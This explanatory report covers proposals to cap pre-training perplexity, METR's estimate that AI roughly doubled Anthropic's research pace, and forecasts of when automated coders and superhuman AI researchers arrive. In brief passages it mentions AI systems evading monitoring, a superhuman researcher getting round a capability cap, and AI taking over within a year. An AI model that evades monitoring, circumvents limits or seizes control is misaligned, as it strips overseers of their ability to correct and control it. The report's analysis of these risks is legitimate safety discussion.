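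Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, arguing that people should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would loosen the limits as safety methods and human abilities improve, and would require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman called perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

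Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool. But loss has a fundamental weakness as the basis for a limit, because it does not depend on RL at all. The figures he gave, as reported by 极客慢生活 and 凤凰网, show this. The last column is Anthropic's internal index of overall ability.

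| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Ability after all training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A cap at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Broader evidence also fits Kaplan's point. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when developers turned to reasoning models and RL. OpenAI's loss was barely falling at the time.

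Kaplan's second objection is that companies could cheat. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that always assigns the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity would be infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one.

Even honest companies would have trouble comparing their scores. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does. If a word carries 1.8 nats of loss, the loss per token is 0.9 for a model that splits it into two tokens and 0.6 for one that splits it into three. Measuring loss per character would fix this if everyone used the same test text.

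The last objection matters most for the balance between routes. Kaplan expects companies under a cap to put more effort into RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. He would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. According to 凤凰网, he suggested combining these measures with a waiting period, proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, during which a company would not use a newly trained model to develop stronger AI.

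The two companies disagree less than this suggests. Pachocki listed advances outside pre-training among the problems with his own idea and never proposed perplexity as the only measure. Each company also has a commercial interest in the choice, since a cap first limits whoever relies most on pre-training.

### How far could a cap shift the balance?

The best available estimate, from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, is that about 52% of the best open models' progress would have continued without better prediction, with a 95% range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on Epoch AI's index to a linear function of the base model's perplexity and the release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models.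 The results were similar whether he measured perplexity on code or on other text, which weakens one of Ord's doubts about OpenAI's figures.

If those rates held under a cap, models would be 6.4 points lower after a year than without it, or about six months behind. But companies would move money and researchers from pre-training to RL. If that raised the remaining progress by 30%, the delay would be only about four months.

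The delay could also be larger. Open developers often train on the output of stronger models, so some of the progress Ivanov found at fixed perplexity may have come from better pre-training elsewhere, which a universal cap would stop. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments suggest that RL achieves more with a better base model, and Khatri and colleagues found that each RL method approaches a ceiling. RL progress might therefore stay strong for a year or two under a cap and then slow down.

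Larsen and colleagues see two ways even that cap could fail. First, an existing base model may already be good enough for RL to turn it into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to progress despite the cap. Second, companies would keep discovering better pre-training methods that they weren't allowed to use, and much of the postponed progress could arrive at once if the cap ended or somebody stole the methods. Larsen and colleagues still support a cap because a temporary delay gives people time to prepare. They would also limit research into better pre-training.

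A perplexity cap could therefore raise the share of RL and other later training in the combination from about half to nearly all, while delaying the combination by months rather than decades. It would do little to bring full RL agents forward unless investors responded by funding them. A superlearner that never predicts text has no perplexity to cap, so a limit meant to cover every route would have to be based on what the finished system can do.

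## What do these abilities imply for the date of transformative AI?

In most current forecasts of transformative AI, AI first learns to complete long coding tasks, then takes over programming at AI companies, and then takes over AI research as a whole. The automated researchers build better AI, which speeds up progress in everything else. The biological anchors report of 2020 instead estimated the computation needed to train a transformative model directly.

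In November 2026, an outside review of Anthropic persuaded several forecasters that AI was already greatly speeding up AI research. Others think the same data show a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning.

### Where the chain could break

RL contributes most at the start of the chain, because a program can check code by running it. Even there, success on tidy test tasks may not carry over to a company's own software. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents, which completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run OpenAI's models.

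The next step after coding is research, which requires *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. This skill is harder to train with RL because a good choice may take weeks to show results. Research also requires computing power to run experiments, no matter how quickly the code is written.

AI systems that automate AI research could automate other work only if their skills carry over or they find better ways to learn. Some work would remain slow even then. An AI system might design a drug in an afternoon, but the clinical trial would still take years.

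People could also choose to slow down. The dates below mostly assume that they don't.

### How the AI Futures Model works

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published its AI Futures Model in December 2025. Its main milestones are:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.
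- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The model estimates how much effective compute each milestone requires and when a company will have it. As AI automates more coding and research, algorithms improve faster, so the later milestones arrive sooner.

The first version used METR's time horizons to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The weakness of this method is that nobody knows which time horizon is long enough. In August 2026 the group added a method based on *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

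months until AC = doubling time × log₂[(uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, put uplift at 2 now and 20 when the Automated Coder (AC) arrives, and he put the doubling time at five months. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, so the AC would arrive in May 2028.

The result depends heavily on current uplift, which is hard to measure. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains that METR's study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in April. With the other figures unchanged, an uplift of 1.2 would move the date to May 2029, and an uplift of 4 to September 2027.

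### How the dates moved during 2026

The table shows the median forecasts of three of the model's developers. These include adjustments for things the model leaves out.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025, AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | – |
| April 2026, AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026, AC | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |
| November 2026, SAR | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

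The last row is for a more demanding milestone than the others, so the final move is larger than it looks.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) attributes the change mainly to faster growth in time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed him, and he now thought an Automated Coder would need an 80% time horizon of one year rather than three.

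In a simplified calculation, the faster trend accounts for about three-quarters of the combined effect of Kokotajlo's two changes. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and a working year is 2,000 hours. A three-year horizon is then 12.6 doublings away, which takes 69 months at the old rate and 50 at the new one. Lowering the requirement from three years to one saves another six months.

The August move came from adding the uplift method and a second method based on revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. The group extrapolated that relationship to the revenue it expects a company with an Automated Coder to earn.

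Kokotajlo was somewhat reassured that all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and each extrapolates from recent progress in the same models. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

Lifland chose a later date to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and shortages of good training data. The forecasts also differ greatly in uncertainty. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive by October 2070.

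The most abrupt change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, and gave a 35% to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only an even chance of SAR before 2029. The biggest reason for the change was a report that METR had published five days earlier.

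### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees.

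The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, called AECI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR said the difference could be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the index did underrate the earlier models, part of the measured acceleration is not real.

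METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other developers. The redactions include the reasons for the 80% figure. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not settle the argument.

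Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. Cotra (2026) estimates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, using only the public version of METR's report.

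The first step separates software progress from hardware progress. Suppose computing power and better algorithms each contribute one unit of growth in effective compute a year, for a total of two. If the total doubles to four while computing power still contributes one unit, algorithms must contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. If computing power starts out contributing half as much as algorithms, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times because METR's figure is uncertain and AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

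The second step separates researchers' work from the computing power they use for experiments. A simple economic model says

speed of algorithmic progress = labour^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

where a is the weight given to labour. If the two matter equally, a is ½, and labour has to grow by the square of the desired speed-up. A range of 2 to 3 becomes 4 to 9.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more labour. Cotra allows for several months of this and arrives at a multiplier of about 10, meaning that a researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. This is more valuable than having ten researchers, because colleagues have to coordinate and wait for one another.

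Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and concluded that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

The answer also depends heavily on a. For algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast, labour has to speed up 6-fold if a is 0.5, 21-fold if it is 0.3, and less than 4-fold if it is 0.7. These figures don't allow for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic once estimated that doubling overall progress would take a speed-up of roughly 40-fold, about ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that a 40-fold speed-up would do much more than double progress.

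Other evidence on labour is hard to interpret. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase still implied a more than twofold speed-up from coding agents alone, assuming the new code was as good as the old, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

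Cotra's steps also show why an Automated Coder might not be enough. If coding takes up 40% of researchers' time and AI reduces that to nothing, researchers work 1.67 times as fast. With a equal to ½, algorithms improve √1.67, or 1.29, times as fast. If algorithms and computing power contribute equally to progress, overall progress speeds up by only about 15%. Cotra's steps require AI to help choose experiments as well as write the code for them.

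### Did reasoning RL simply arrive late at Anthropic?

After METR's report, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, proposed an explanation that doesn't involve AI researchers. OpenAI's models accounted for the near-doubling in how fast the best ECI scores rose in 2024, while Anthropic's did not speed up that year. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled in late 2025, and its scores have risen in a fairly straight line since.

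On this reading, each company sped up once, when it began using RL for reasoning on a large scale. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. If agents had later doubled the pace again, the leading models should now be improving about four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't.

OpenAI's faster trend continued for longer than Anthropic's has so far, without much help from agents. This also weakens one argument for METR's view, which is that Anthropic's faster pace has lasted about a year and that this might be too long for a single improvement in training to explain.

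The main reason to doubt nostalgebraist's reading is that METR had access to Anthropic's data on RL and pre-training and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Both accounts could be partly right. METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025, so RL may have started the acceleration and AI assistance may have driven it later.

Unreleased models continue the steeper trend, which makes it hard to argue that progress jumped once with Claude Mythos and then returned to the old rate. Anthropic's public models alone could fit that explanation, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

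dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted a jump at Mythos plus a slope about 1.6 times the old one, which matched the data well. This commenter suspected that progress was 1.5 times as fast for much of 2026 and had only recently reached double. Hiring may also have contributed: one of the 11 researchers quoted by METR called it the biggest factor. Another preferred an explanation that appears in the report only as "[redacted non-AI factor]".

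### What would separate the two readings?

OpenAI's researchers also have very capable agents, so if agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI should show something similar. *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) argues that it doesn't. OpenAI's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July and changed far more code, but the number of experiments per researcher had almost stopped growing. This is evidence against METR's conclusion unless the experiments had become much better, which is possible because researchers who are short of computing power could use extra labour to choose experiments more carefully.

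Pre-training loss doesn't depend on RL, so something else must have improved to cause the faster fall that Cotra and Denain measured at OpenAI in 2026. That improvement need not have come from AI assistance. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years. OpenAI could then apply two years of ordinary research at once, using computing power it already had.

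OpenAI's capability scores also show no matching acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A better base model might therefore gain less than expected if it uses longer reasoning poorly.

For Anthropic, the most useful figures would be each model's pre-training loss and RL compute, with dates. If Nostalgebraist's reading is right, these should show a large increase in RL around late 2025 and no matching change in loss. The loss curve from Kaplan provides the loss data but not the RL compute. A sharp fall in loss would rule out RL as the only cause, though a backlog of ordinary research could still explain the fall.

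Anthropic could test the effect of AI directly by randomly assigning some research teams its latest models and others year-old ones. The company would lose some progress, but it would no longer have to rely on employees' guesses.

Otherwise, another year of AECI scores may show whether RL sped up Anthropic's progress once or AI assistance is still accelerating it. AECI is rising by roughly 30 points a year. If the speedup happened only once, the score should rise by another 30 points over the next year. If AI assistance keeps growing and doubles the pace again by the end of that year, the score should rise by about 43. After six months the difference would be only three points, which is easy to mistake for noise.

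### How much does the answer change the date?

The faster pace brings the milestones closer even if progress doesn't accelerate further. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several methods to estimate when SAR would arrive.

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of research tasks Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
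| Extend the labour speed-up reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs in which AI has already sped progress up 1.7-fold | February 2027 |

The first three don't include any speed-up from automation, so SAR could still arrive in 2027 or 2028 even if nostalgebraist is right. The larger effect would be on forecasts of superintelligence soon after SAR, which depend on AI research feeding back into itself. The method based on research taste also assumes that Anthropic's gains on well-specified tasks extend to choosing experiments, where METR has much less evidence.

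The February date deserves less weight because it is based only on the runs that reached a speed-up of about 1.7 by November, which treats METR's estimate as certain. The 1.7 comes from METR's figures, since 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale is 2^0.8. Before the report, even Kokotajlo's version of the model put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

Suppose METR would certainly have produced such a report if the true speed-up was at least 1.7, and had a 10% chance of producing it if the speed-up was smaller. Someone who trusted the old model, and so started from a 4% probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7, should raise that probability to only 29% and remain doubtful. If they thought the model too cautious and started from 20%, the probability rises to 71%, which gives them good reason to accept METR's figure. Lifland and colleagues took the surprise as a sign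 that their model was wrong, but could not establish why.

### How far apart are forecasters?

Paul Christiano, who once expected fairly smooth progress, is now among those who expect the fastest change. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and has called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz puts the probability of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it had arrived by the end of 2028.

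Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, expects what he calls *lossy self-improvement*. In his view, AI will help companies sustain progress as it becomes more expensive, but will not cause a runaway acceleration. He gives three reasons:

- The research that AI can automate is too narrow to speed up progress much overall.
- Adding more agents in parallel brings diminishing returns.
- Computing power and company politics limit the development of large models, and AI can do little about either.

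Lambert also thinks the anxious culture of the leading labs amplifies fears about AI, though he acknowledges that they may have made breakthroughs he doesn't know about. He quotes Richard Ngo, who doesn't expect superintelligence within eight years but does expect enough change that people with short timelines will seem to have been right.

Lambert wrote in September, before METR's report. The report challenges his first reason most directly and is weaker evidence against the others, because progress can double and still run into a shortage of computing power later.

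Lambert's essay also includes a language model's summary of the forecasts three AI researchers gave Patel in an interview. The figures are years from the interview date.

| Milestone | O'Neill | Millidge | Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do a month of ordinary office work | 1 to 2 | About 3 | About 1, unevenly |
| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | 5 to 10 | Finds 2 plausible | About 2 |
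| AI beats top experts at all computer work | 5 to 10 | About 5 in areas that laboratories focus on | 3 to 4 |

In the middle row, Charlie O'Neill thinks a tenfold productivity gain is at least five years away, while Cotra's calculation implies that Anthropic may already have one. Some of the gap may come from different definitions of productivity, but these forecasters seem to disagree about the present as much as the future, so better measurements inside AI companies would be especially valuable.

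### Whose forecasts have held up?

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts from several groups, including his own, with about 18 months of results.

| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
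| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (researchers surveyed in December 2024) | September 2026 |

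The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that what they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

These misses are not independent. Todd traces many of his own to one mistake, doubting that the faster progress after 2024 would continue. Someone who extended that trend would have done well on most of these questions even if they knew nothing about when AI would automate research.

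*AI 2027* has one of the better forecasting records. In August its writers estimated that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, up from about 65% in April. This is their own assessment, and it depends on which measures they include. The scenario predicted that the largest company would have $38 billion in annual revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. It also predicted that China would merge its AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen, and it overestimated public attention to AI. After METR's report, the writers calculated that AI's contribution to research was five months ahead of the scenario.

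This record is a good reason to take the group's forecasts about the early steps seriously. It is weaker evidence about the later steps, because no forecast of what happens after AI automates research can be checked yet. The forecasters who expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, including Todd, were right. Transformative AI could therefore still come several years after a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if factories, laboratories and institutions change slowly.

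In September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an automated "research intern" on schedule, and that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher 18 months later, by March 2028. If milestones continue to take between one and three times as long as company leaders forecast, the automated researcher will arrive between March 2028 and March 2031.
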